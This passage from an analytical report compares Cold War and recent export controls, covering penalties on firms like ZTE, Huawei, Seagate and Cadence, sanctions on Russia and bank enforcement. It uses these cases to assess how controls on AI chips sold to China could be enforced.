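European governments told their firms to ignore the American ban and honour the contracts. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Reagan, complained that the policy was causing layoffs in Britain and said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister warned it might be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, five months after extending them, and the allies agreed to study a common approach to trade with the East. Lind and Mastanduno cite the judgement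 that the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected".

Toshiba's machines reached Leningrad because false paperwork got past two governments. In the pipeline case, European governments knew exactly what their companies were shipping and ordered them to ship it, so better inspection would have made no difference. The equipment was not on CoCom's lists, and those governments had never agreed that it should be. American law applied to the companies, but their own governments were prepared to overrule it.

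Persuasion took longer but achieved more. At American urging, CoCom held a ministerial-level meeting in January 1982, its first in 25 years according to the National Academies. It had held two more high-level meetings by 1985. The first of these meetings began a comprehensive review of the dual-use list, and by 1985 the members had added selected items to their controls.

### Would China be harder to restrict?

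The Jamestown Foundation credits export controls with a critical role in the West's Cold War victory, and Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". Part of Jamestown's evidence is that Russia after 1989 looked to visitors like America in the early 1950s. But central planning explains this lag at least as well as the embargo does, because central planning also held back industries that CoCom never touched.

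The case for CoCom is stronger if its aim was only to keep the West ahead in military technology. Even Lind and Mastanduno, who are pessimistic about export controls, accept that it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the members had settled on a narrow list of controlled goods, and that it plausibly helped preserve the Western lead.

Some argue that controls on China will be harder to sustain than the Cold War embargo was. Trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, was at most 10% of the overall trade of the countries in CoCom, which coordinated the embargo. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's members also belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, while the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China. CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, but the United States now negotiates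 with each government separately. Chinese companies have stockpiled during the delay between an American announcement and matching rules elsewhere.

On trade, the optimists mostly agree. Jamestown also thinks that enforcement was manageable largely because the Soviet and Chinese economies had cut themselves off.

Total trade is only a rough guide to how much a control will harm an ally's economy. The pipeline quarrel broke out even though trade with the Soviet bloc was small, because some companies had large contracts and some towns had jobs at risk. A narrow control on AI chips could in principle leave almost all of Germany's trade with China untouched. Total trade matters mainly because China could retaliate against any part of it, including industries unrelated to chips, and China has much more trade to threaten than the Soviet Union had.

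Lind and Mastanduno's other main argument is that we should expect less from controls because Chinese companies are far better than Soviet ones at using the technology they obtain. They are surely right about smuggled goods, since a chip that reaches a capable Chinese developer is more useful than a machine that sat in a Soviet factory. But keeping a chip from a company that would have used it well also hurts China more than keeping a computer from a ministry that would have wasted it hurt the Soviet Union. Chinese companies' skill therefore increases both the harm from smuggling and the benefit of stopping it, so it doesn't follow that controls will achieve less than CoCom did.

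AI chips may be easier to control than the goods under the Cold War embargo, since leading chips have far fewer suppliers than milling machines did, let alone the typewriters on CoCom's early lists. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the United States and its partners dominate the relevant technology, as they did in the Cold War. But they expect the list of controlled goods to grow as it did then, and each addition gives an ally another reason to object.

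These writers also disagree about whether to rebuild CoCom. Jamestown wants a new version with effective enforcement, and Drezner's finding that sanctions coalitions hold together better when an international organisation backs them gives that proposal some support. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because they think a formal body aimed at China would force governments to choose sides, and some, such as South Korea, might refuse to join. Washington would then face pressure to sanction its own allies, as it did over the pipeline.

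## What happens when single companies are cut off or fined?

Congress punished Toshiba and Kongsberg years after their machines had reached Leningrad. The United States can also act against a buyer by forbidding other companies to supply it. Since 2017, BIS has used both methods against Chinese companies and the firms that sell to them. Losing suppliers hurts a company within weeks, whereas a seller is usually fined years after the buyer has received the goods.

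The harshest measure against a buyer is a denial order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, a short guide to the law, explains that a company under such an order may not take part in any transaction covered by US export rules, and that nobody else may enter into one with it. By contrast, suppliers of a company on the Entity List can apply for licences to sell to it.

### ZTE

ZTE, based in Shenzhen, was China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment. In March 2017 it agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea, making false statements and obstructing justice, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). Orrick's *ZTE Trade Controls Denial Order* (2018) notes that the settlement included a criminal plea. ZTE paid $892 million of the total. BIS also drew up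 a suspended seven-year denial order, which would take effect only if ZTE broke the agreement.

ZTE broke its settlement with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) within a year. The law firm Akin Gump reports that ZTE had promised to discipline the people responsible and told BIS it was doing so, but paid them bonuses instead. ZTE began to correct its false statements only after BIS asked for information in February 2018, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement*. On 15 April, BIS activated its denial order against ZTE, which was to run until March 2025.

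According to JD Supra, American companies supplied an estimated 25–30% of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm's phone chips. The remaining components were of little use to ZTE because it could not sell phones without processors. ZTE (2018) protested that it had a compliance committee under its chief executive and a global team of export control experts. Within four weeks it had stopped its main operations and, according to Global Trade Magazine, blamed the loss of its American suppliers.

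On 13 May President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working together to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote. Thompson Hine (2018), a law firm, notes that he did this against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials. In June BIS and ZTE signed a new settlement:

- ZTE would pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, to forfeit if it offended again.
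- It would replace its directors and senior managers.
- For ten years it would pay for a team of compliance coordinators whom BIS would choose and who would answer to BIS, according to the Benton Institute's *Commerce Sec Ross Announces $1.4 Billion ZTE Settlement*.
- BIS would hold a new ten-year denial order over the company, again suspended.

Commerce put ZTE's total penalties at $2.29 billion, according to EMSNow's *Secretary Ross Announces $1.4 Billion ZTE Settlement*. Excluding the money in escrow, the total is about $1.89 billion. The denial order had lasted three months.

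The $892 million in penalties that ZTE paid in 2017 didn't stop it from lying to BIS, but losing its chip supply shut it down in under a month. BIS could enforce the cutoff without border inspections because ZTE used up parts every day and its American suppliers were large companies with a lot to lose from breaking a well-publicised order.

The order was also hard to keep in place because it did so much damage. A fine costs a company's owners money, but a shutdown threatens its workers' jobs and leaves its customers without support. Some of ZTE's customers were network operators far from China. In Bapat and Kwon's model, a government hesitates to enforce a restriction because its own firms lose sales. But the job losses Trump mentioned were in China, which suggests that a large partner can also get a restriction lifted by raising it in talks between heads of government.

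Whether the reversal was a failure depends on the aim. Commerce said it wanted to change ZTE's behaviour, and a working company with BIS monitors inside it arguably serves that aim better than a bankrupt one. But other large Chinese companies had seen the US government negotiate away its harshest penalty in a few weeks.

### Huawei

BIS put Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Four days later it issued a temporary general licence that let suppliers keep supporting existing networks and phones, and it renewed the licence repeatedly until August 2020.

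The listing left a larger gap. It applied only to items under US jurisdiction, and Huawei designed many of its own processors and had TSMC make them in Taiwan. BIS began to close this gap with a rule in May 2020 and widened that rule on 17 August. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023), a foreign-made item then needed a licence, even if it was not on a control list, when two conditions held. The first was that the seller knew a listed Huawei company was a party to the deal. The second was that the factory, or a major piece of its equipment, was a direct product of certain American technology or software. Practically every advanced chip factory in the world met the second condition.

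Huawei's annual reports show that the second measure mattered much more. Revenue grew by 19% in 2019 despite the listing, and by a further 4% in 2020, to 891 billion yuan. In 2021, the first full year under the new rule, it fell by 29%, to 637 billion. Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and, by analysts' estimates, around 35 million in 2021.

The fall in Huawei's phone sales overstates what China lost. In November 2020 Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, to a group of Chinese buyers. Honor could then buy American chips because it no longer belonged to a company on the Entity List, so some of the phones missing from Huawei's sales still reached Chinese customers under another owner. The sale was still a loss for Huawei, which gave up the brand largely because it couldn't get chips for it.

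Huawei kept operating, unlike ZTE. It had stockpiled many chips before the rule took effect and had its own design teams, and BIS licensed some sales to it, including Qualcomm processors for 4G phones. It also had a big home market for network equipment, which needs far fewer advanced chips than phones do.

In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor Huawei had designed itself. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, made the processor. By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, 3% below its 2020 peak.

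So the 2020 rule cost Huawei about three years in its phone business. That is a real effect on capability, and a much better documented one than CoCom's. It was temporary, however, and the rule gave Huawei every reason to move its orders to Chinese suppliers. (Its chip production since then belongs with the controls on chipmaking machines, which set the limits on it.)

### Fines on sellers

The rule on Huawei applied to suppliers worldwide, and BIS enforces such rules mainly by fining companies that break them. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction. Criminal penalties can reach $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Sellers have paid very different amounts for illegal dealings with Chinese companies.

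| Seller (year of penalty) | Penalty | Illegal sales | Penalty ÷ sales | Years since first offence | Years since last offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | $300m | $1,105m | 0.27 | 3 | 2 |
| Cadence (2025) | $140m | $45m | 3.1 | 10 | 4 |
| Exyte (2026) | $1.5m | $2.9m | 0.53 | 5 | 4 |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $252m | $126m | 2.0 | 5 | 4 |
| Bosch (2026) | $36m | $72m | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |

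Seagate, Toshiba and Western Digital were the only companies that could supply Huawei with hard disk drives. Toshiba and Western Digital stopped selling to Huawei after the August 2020 rule, but Seagate announced that it would continue, which made it Huawei's only source. In the next 13 months, Seagate sold Huawei 7.4 million drives and extended it more than $1 billion in credit, which let Huawei buy more than it otherwise could have.

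Seagate's $300 million penalty was a record for a BIS case of its kind, but the law would have allowed about $2.2 billion. BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales. A company that expects a fine of about twice its profit will still come out ahead on average if it thinks BIS has a less than even chance of catching it. Seagate got five years to pay, at $15 million a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate Hit with $300 Million Fine for Shipping 7.4 Million HDDs*. At an interest rate of 5%, those instalments were worth about $265 million at the start.

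Cadence, a Californian company, makes software and hardware for designing chips. For a long time, its Chinese subsidiary supplied the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that BIS had listed in 2015 over supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons simulation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* reports that Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues about the listing the same day. Three months later, the head of sales in China told staff to call the customer by an alias in English and to use its real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

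Bacic (2025), in *American Leader in Semiconductor Design Agrees To Pay $140M*, puts the illegal sales at $45.3 million. Cadence paid three times that because prosecutors also brought a criminal case. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the criminal part consisted of a fine of about $72 million and a forfeiture of $45 million, equal to the value of the exports. Each agency credited Cadence for part of what the company paid the other.

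Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, lawfully sold SMIC about $1.4 billion worth of equipment between 2016 and September 2020, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. BIS then required licences, and in December 2020 put SMIC on the Entity List. Applied began sending part-built machines from Massachusetts to its Korean subsidiary, which finished and tested them and shipped them to SMIC. The company's theory was that this work made them Korean products outside US jurisdiction.

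BIS rejected the theory and charged Applied Materials with 56 violations. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports that internal messages showed the company's staff worried about losing SMIC to competitors. The company blamed a misunderstanding of the regulations (Applied Materials, 2026). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their inquiries without action, but BIS imposed the largest civil penalty the law allowed.

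The other two companies in the table paid about half the value of their sales. Exyte, a German builder of chip factories, reported itself after its Chinese affiliate arranged for local suppliers to deliver parts such as flowmeters to SMIC. It faced a maximum penalty of $5.7 million, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company*. Bosch sold sensors and software to Huawei without licences from September 2020 to September 2024. The sales were worth $72 million, according to Morales (2026), *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that Bosch cooperated with investigators and became the first company to escape prosecution under a new Justice Department policy.

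Cooperation therefore cut the fine to about a quarter of the civil maximum. BIS presumably accepts this because it would never hear about many violations otherwise. But the discount also lowers the fine a company can expect if it makes an illegal sale and reports itself later.

### Are fines just a cost of doing business?

Under Secretary Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that too many companies had seen export controls as "a cost of doing business – not a reason to change behavior." He said this had changed dramatically under the current administration. His evidence, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*, was that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that civil penalties had doubled again by the time he spoke.

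The increase looks large partly because 2024 was an unusually quiet year. In 2023, Seagate's fine alone was $300 million. A few large cases also dominate the totals. BIS completed 53 civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year and imposed $108 million in penalties, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Cadence accounted for $95 million of that, so the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000 each.

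Kessler's head of enforcement was less confident. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) told a House subcommittee in February that the financial penalties in the 2018 act were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He was also asking for more money and tougher penalties, so he had a reason to stress the shortfall. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) announced a bill that would double the transaction-based maximum to four times the value of the sale. Legislation to raise the fines was still pending in Congress in September 2026, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*.

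The dates of the offences give some support to Kessler's complaint about the past. Bosch kept selling to Huawei for 17 months after BIS fined Seagate a record sum for doing the same. Lambda Research, a small American maker of optical design software, agreed in October 2026 to pay $2 million for 66 violations involving customers such as Huawei's Japanese subsidiary. Those violations continued until August 2025, more than two years after the Seagate fine.

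Lambda, however, doesn't seem to have weighed the fine against the profit. It had no written export procedures or trained staff, and some of the violations were automatic software updates sent to a customer after BIS had listed it, as Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) explains. A higher maximum fine would do little about a company that doesn't know the rules. Training might help, but CSIS finds that the government has slowed training and outreach while raising penalties.

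Cadence's sales staff in China earned commission on the deals that broke the rules, and they hid the customer's identity from the compliance staff. The company, and so its shareholders, paid the $140 million ten years after the first offence. A larger expected fine might have persuaded the board to spend more on compliance, but it would hardly have worried a salesperson who expected to have left by then.

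There is also evidence that companies comply. Two of the three hard-drive makers stopped selling to Huawei as soon as the rule took effect, although BIS had not yet fined anyone under it. Cadence dropped the military university in September 2020 but let a related chip company take over the university's contracts, so its compliance was patchy even then. In March 2021 an internal review led Cadence to stop supplying that company too, a month before BIS listed it. Applied Materials has agreed to audits, and the compliance staff and executives responsible for the shipments have left.

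Promises in a settlement are weak evidence that a company has changed its behaviour, as ZTE's bonuses show. Comparing the number of violations before and after penalties went up would give good evidence, but that will take time. The companies in the table paid between three and ten years after their first offence, and all of those offences began before 2022. If investigations keep taking about five years, most cases about conduct after the 2025 increase won't appear until around 2030. Until then, the claim that behaviour has changed rests mostly on statements by the officials who raised the penalties.

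It seems that most large companies obey a clear rule without needing a fine, while a minority test its limits when they could lose an important customer. Penalties like Seagate's were affordable for that minority. The penalties on Cadence and Applied Materials exceeded the value of the sales and would deter a company that expected BIS to find out.

### A seller with few rivals

Like Seagate's hard drives, AI chips are made by only a few companies, so each company's decision matters a great deal to the buyer. As more of them obey the rule, the last one can earn more by breaking it. BIS can watch so few companies closely, but it needs to watch all of them.

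The maximum civil penalty also deters companies with high profit margins less, because it is based on the value of the sale rather than the profit. If a seller keeps 10% of each sale as profit and faces a fine of twice the sale's value, illegal sales lose money on average once the chance of a penalty exceeds 5%. If it keeps 70%, which is closer to what a dominant chip designer can earn, the chance must exceed 35%. The bill to double the maximum would lower that threshold to 17.5%.

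BIS could in principle threaten the leading AI chip company with a denial order, as it did when it attached suspended orders to its settlements with Seagate and Applied Materials. But an active order would stop the company's exports to every country, including allies that depend on its products. After the president backed down over ZTE, a foreign company, nobody at a dominant American one is likely to fully believe the threat.

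Asking a supplier for its records may work better than penalties. Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, in 2024, but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. This is only one case, and the request may not have been the reason, because Singaporean and American officials also visited Megaspeed that month. But Nvidia acted within weeks, while every company in the table kept its case open for years.

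Fines on the chip designer also depend on what it knew. Most of the sellers in the table dealt with the listed company directly or through a subsidiary. A smuggler is more likely to buy AI chips from a reseller and give a false destination, which lets the designer say it didn't know. The legal definition of knowledge covers awareness of a high probability, so that defence shouldn't always succeed. But according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, a Senate investigation criticised BIS for failing to bring cases on this basis and for relying on voluntary cooperation from chip companies. Most prosecutions over AI chips have been of the smugglers.

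Cutting off the buyer would also work more slowly on an AI developer than it did on ZTE. A phone maker needs a new processor for every phone it sells, but a developer that already owns 50,000 AI chips can train models on them for years after its last delivery. It falls further behind only as rivals elsewhere install better chips. Its position is closer to Huawei's, with stocks to draw on and time to look for other suppliers. The ban on sales to ZTE lasted three months, while a ban on sales to an AI developer would have to last years to do much harm.

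## Can banks and third countries be made to enforce?

BIS can monitor a supplier the size of Seagate much more easily than a Hong Kong trading company with two employees and a rented mailbox. In 2024 the bureau had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of just under $200 million to enforce controls on hundreds of kinds of technology, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. Foreign banks and customs services see far more of this trade than BIS does. Since 2022 the United States and the European Union have tried to get them to enforce restrictions on Russia.

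### What Europe stopped selling and kept buying

In 2021 Russia accounted for roughly 6% of the EU's trade in goods, while the EU accounted for more than a third of Russia's. Russia also supplied about 45% of the EU's imported gas and more than a quarter of its imported crude oil. European exporters depended on Russia much less than energy importers did. Even neighbouring Finland sent Russia only 5% of its goods exports, and losing them did limited damage to Finnish manufacturing, according to the Bank of Finland Bulletin's *The collapse of trade with Russia has had a limited effect*.

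European governments therefore acted fastest on their exports to Russia. Within days of the invasion on 24 February 2022, they restricted exports of military technology. On 2 March the EU banned dealings with Russia's central bank and cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, dates the EU's ban on Russian oil to June, but the ban took effect only towards the end of the year. It did not cover gas. The EU did not agree on an end date for Russian gas imports until December 2025, and it gave itself until autumn 2027 to stop buying pipeline gas.

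The United States made exceptions too. It did not impose full sanctions on Gazprombank, which handled payments for gas, until November 2024. American companies bought $623 million of Russian enriched uranium that year, according to *The Evolution of the US Russia Sanctions Regime*, in which the Free Russia Foundation, an advocacy group, argues against such exemptions.

### The list of battlefield goods

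Western governments banned goods that made up 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value, far too much for customs officers to watch closely. In 2023 the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan drew up a common high-priority list of the items that mattered most, based on the Western parts in Russian weapons found in Ukraine. Kharon's *Chinese Firms Help Russia Acquire Military Items, U.S. Intelligence Report Says* describes an early version with 38 entries. The current list has 50, in six tiers. The top tier contains integrated circuits, and lower tiers cover radio equipment, bearings, optical parts and computer-controlled machine tools (the kind of equipment Toshiba Machine sold to Leningrad).

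Each entry on the high-priority items list is a six-digit code from the Harmonized System, which almost all customs services use to classify goods. A bank clerk in Istanbul can therefore check an invoice against the list without knowing anything about missiles. In a May 2023 alert that named nine of the codes, the US Treasury and BIS asked banks to do roughly this (McKinney, 2023, *U.S. FinCEN & BIS High Priority Items List*).

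The codes are crude, though. Code 854231 covers every kind of processor and controller, including those used in washing machines and cruise missiles.

### How much still reached Russia

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so researchers have to use its partners' figures or unofficially obtained Russian customs records, which are incomplete after 2023.

Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, matched customs records of individual shipments to Russia up to December 2023 with about 72,000 banned combinations of product and exporting country. The war disrupted all trade with Russia, so to avoid overstating the effect of the bans, they compared how banned and permitted imports changed after the invasion. Russia's imports of products from countries that had banned their export fell by 55% relative to permitted imports. Imports of the same products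 from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150%. Counting all sources, imports of the banned products fell by 27%, so other routes made up for about half of the loss.

Russian customs forms record where goods originated as well as where they were shipped from. They show that about two-thirds of the extra imports from friendly countries originated in countries that had banned their export to Russia. Ito finds only limited evidence of this kind of rerouting. He checked annual trade statistics up to 2024, product by product, to see whether countries that bought more from the EU also sold more to Russia. That method can easily miss re-exports through China, which buys so many Western components that the share it sends on to Russia barely shows in the total. The customs forms are better evidence on this point, at least up to 2023.

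*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly series from the Kyiv School of Economics, uses sales reported by Russia's trading partners to track its imports of the high-priority goods up to late 2025. These imports fell by more than half in value, even though Russia's arms factories needed more of the goods. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75%.

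Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) seem to contradict this in *Working Around Sanctions*, which finds that countries outside the sanctions fully replaced the lost supply for 73% of the high-priority products. But they count every product equally, while the Kyiv researchers add up dollar values, so a few expensive products with large losses could account for much of the difference. The Kyiv total also leaves out some trade. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023, publishes no product-level figures, and Kazakhstan's stop in February 2024.

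Chips were among the hardest goods for Russia to replace. Before the war it bought most of them from the Netherlands, and purchases tripled to $63 million in December 2021, presumably because Russia was stockpiling. Chinese manufacturers couldn't fill the gap. Hong Kong became the main source, but its sales hardly made up for the Dutch supply alone. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, suspect that most of the chips arriving through Hong Kong are still Western ones.

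Smaller countries also carried some of the trade. Emlinger and Lefebvre report that Russia's imports of restricted goods from Turkey more than tripled between 2021 and 2023, and those from Armenia rose elevenfold. Ito estimates that the EU's bans raised exports of the banned goods from Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Iran to Russia by 63%. Some exporters didn't need a middleman abroad. They declared goods as bound for Central Asia and sent them through Russia, where the goods stayed.

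### What Russia paid

Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that Russia's import prices rose by 13% on average after the invasion and by 122% for high-priority goods. Higher transport and insurance costs account for some of the average increase, but most of it seems to have gone to suppliers as profit.

The Kyiv researchers give two measures of the markup. In 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for high-priority goods, a premium of about 300%. Across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war. Both can be true because they use different baselines. Suppose a Chinese part sells for $1 to most buyers, while the world average for its customs code, which includes German and Japanese parts, is $3. A Russian buyer who pays $4 is paying 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world average. Russia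 may also buy better parts than the typical Chinese customer, since it already paid China a premium in 2021, so neither number isolates the cost of the sanctions.

A seller can charge much more when the buyer has nowhere else to go. Machine tools are the only tier in which Russia has increased its imports, and the premium it pays China for them quickly rose to nearly 300%. A Cato Institute research brief describes the reverse case, in which sellers had only one set of buyers left. After Ukraine banned trade with the separatist-held Donbas in 2017, Russian traders bought Donbas coal well below the world price because the mines had no other customer. They sold coal to Ukraine at about the world price because Ukraine could have bought elsewhere.

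### Why a foreign bank obeys

The United States has no authority over a Turkish bank that moves lira or yuan for a Russian arms maker. It can still punish the bank with secondary sanctions, which work like this:

1. To make dollar payments for its customers, the Turkish bank needs an account at a bank in the United States (a correspondent account).
2. The American bank has to obey the US Treasury.
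3. If the Turkish bank serves the arms maker, the Treasury can order American banks to close its account, or freeze its assets in the United States.
4. The Turkish bank can then no longer serve any customer who needs dollars, and banks in other countries will probably avoid it as well.

Kenyon writes in *Secondary Sanctions* that a bank can do business with Russia's military or have access to the dollar, but not both.

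This is an easy decision for most banks. A bank that earns $5 million a year from Russian trade and $500 million from business that depends on dollars should drop the Russian trade if it sees more than about a 1% chance that Washington will cut it off from dollars. A smuggler can tolerate a much higher risk (14% in the earlier example) because he would lose only a shipment and a fine. But a small bank that earns $5 million from Russian trade and $1 million from dollar business would lose more by complying than by being cut off, so the threat can't deter it.

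Banks already took the Treasury seriously before 2022. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving dollars through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. This was an ordinary breach of US law because the money had passed through New York. Kuiken and Schriver, writing in The Wire China, say the penalties on BNP Paribas and HSBC pushed banks worldwide to build systems that can detect front companies.

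Iran also found a way around secondary sanctions. In late 2011 the United States threatened to penalize foreign banks that did business with Iran. The Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank, kept serving Iran, and the United States cut it off from the American financial system the following year. Koning (2024) calls this kind of bank "sacrificial". It has little American business to lose, so it can accept the penalty and keep handling payments that larger banks refuse.

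### The order of December 2023

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions for serving Russia's war industry. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said Russia was moving more of its trade and payments through third countries, according to Thompson Hine's *President Biden Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Foreign Financial Institutions Facilitating Certain Transactions* (2024). Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) notes that the Treasury could punish a bank that had handled a payment unknowingly. A bank could not defend itself with a customer's false paperwork, so it had good reason to refuse doubtful payments.

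Banks reacted to Biden's sanctions order within weeks. Ukrinform's *Chinese banks tighten restrictions on Russia after Biden's sanctions order* reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that at least two Chinese banks ordered audits of their Russian business and that banks planned to drop customers in Russia's arms industry, whatever currency they used. Banks in Turkey delayed some payments for Russian oil, which the order had not explicitly targeted, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. By mid-2024 Chinese banks were sending back about 80% of Russia's yuan payments, according to a Russian state-controlled outlet cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Chinese banks curb Russia transactions with eye on global financial markets*.

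Trade fell by much less. S&P Global (2024) estimates that Russia's high-priority imports came to $1.44 billion in the three months to July 2024, 21.7% below a year earlier. The premium Russia paid China didn't jump after the order either. One reason is that a trader can try another bank when one refuses a payment. If each bank has an 80% chance of refusing, and each decides independently, a trader who tries ten banks has an 89% chance of getting the money through.

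Traders also found banks with less to fear from sanctions. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* reports that regional Chinese banks process payments for sanctioned oil. The Free Russia Foundation counted about 200 smaller Russian banks that stayed on SWIFT. When Western governments punished foreign banks, they chose small ones. The United States sanctioned Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan in January 2025, and the EU listed two rural banks on China's border with Russia that July.

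The threat of secondary sanctions worked best in India. In 2023 Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million a month of tier 3A goods there, mostly electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. Purchases reached $69 million in June 2024. The US Treasury reportedly warned India's banking association in July. Purchases still rose to $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the threat, though Russia and India were also trying to balance their trade.

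By 2026 direct sales of high-priority goods from the sanctioning countries to Russia had practically stopped. About three-quarters of the remaining supply came from China, and Ukrainian investigators still regularly found Western parts in Russian weapons. In May 2026 the Ukrainian group StateWatch published *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion*, a study of the schemes that buyers use in Hong Kong to get microelectronics and other critical goods.

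### Pressure on governments

American and European officials also pressed the governments of countries along the smuggling routes, and several of the smaller routes shrank. By August 2024, Turkey's quarterly sales of high-priority goods to Russia were down 78% from a year earlier, according to S&P Global. Malaysia's monthly sales peaked at $20 million that month, then fell below $1 million for most of 2025.

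As Turkey, the Emirates and the former Soviet states came under scrutiny, part of the trade moved to China and Hong Kong. According to B4Ukraine, more goods from European and Japanese companies reached Russia by that route, but fewer from American companies did. American companies may have policed their distributors more strictly, but the trade figures alone can't establish that.

The EU relies less on threats to banks. It requires exporters of certain sensitive goods to put a clause in their contracts that forbids resale to Russia, and it issued guidance on the wording in 2024, according to S&P Global. The clause gives a European seller grounds to sue or drop a distributor, but it helps only if the seller finds out where the goods went and wants to act. Since June 2023 the EU has also had the power to ban sales of a particular product to a third country that keeps passing it on to Russia.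 It treated this power as a last resort, and the European Commission first proposed using it in February 2026, for machine tools and radios. A ban on one product is a milder threat than cutting off a bank. It also punishes honest buyers in that country, which is probably why European governments waited so long.

### Did the sanctions achieve their aim?

The EU said it wanted to weaken Russia's economy, deprive it of critical technology and limit its ability to fight. There is decent evidence that it achieved the first two aims. Egorov and colleagues find that revenue fell by 14% at Russian companies that had relied on imports before they were banned, and by about 20% at those in science and technology. Military suppliers also lost revenue, and competitors did not make up the lost output. Russia still kept fighting. It may have fought less effectively than it would have with free access to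 Western parts, but we can't tell from trade data.

*Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) simulates a credible threat by Western governments in 2021 to impose the sanctions that were in force against Russia by 2024. In the model, the threat could have prevented the invasion of Ukraine. The model assumes that Moscow would have believed the threat, which is a strong assumption because the governments making it depended on Russian gas.

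### What carries over to AI chips

Kuiken and Schriver want the Treasury and Commerce to extend the checks that banks make on technology sales to Russia to chip sales to China. The main obstacle is that China would now be the target. Large Chinese banks turned away Russian customers because that business was small compared with their dollar business, and China's government could tolerate the inconvenience. It would care much more about payments for chips that its own AI companies want. It could order banks to process those payments, or route them through a bank like the Bank of Kunlun.

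Washington could not easily punish a large Chinese bank either. Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia?* explains that doing so would make it hard for American companies to pay Chinese factories and would send US prices soaring. Bapat and Kwon's problem arises here too, but enforcement would hurt American importers as well as exporters.

The threat should still work on banks in intermediary countries. A smuggler who buys AI servers through a front company in Singapore or Malaysia will usually have to pay the supplier in dollars, and the front company's bank needs access to dollars much more than it needs one customer. Payments for AI chips are also more conspicuous than payments for the cheap components in a drone. A bank's existing systems can flag a company founded last year that pays $100 million for servers.

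Customs codes would help less than they did with Russia. An AI chip shipped on its own can share a code with a washing-machine controller, and most AI chips cross borders inside servers, under codes that also cover ordinary computers. Banks often don't see the code either. They examine shipping documents when they finance a sale, but in most trade the buyer pays an invoice, and the bank sees little more than the names of the two parties and the amount.

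Screening would also flag many honest buyers. Suppose one payment in 1,000 for servers in a trading hub involves smuggling, and a bank's system catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Only about one in 26 flagged payments would involve smuggling. A bank that faced punishment even for unknowing mistakes might refuse all 26, much as Turkish banks held up oil payments that nobody had asked them to stop. Buyers would complain to the governments of these hubs, most of which are friendly to the United States.

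A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad instead of buying them pays for a service, which has no customs code at all.

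## How many restricted chips reach China, and what do inspections stop?

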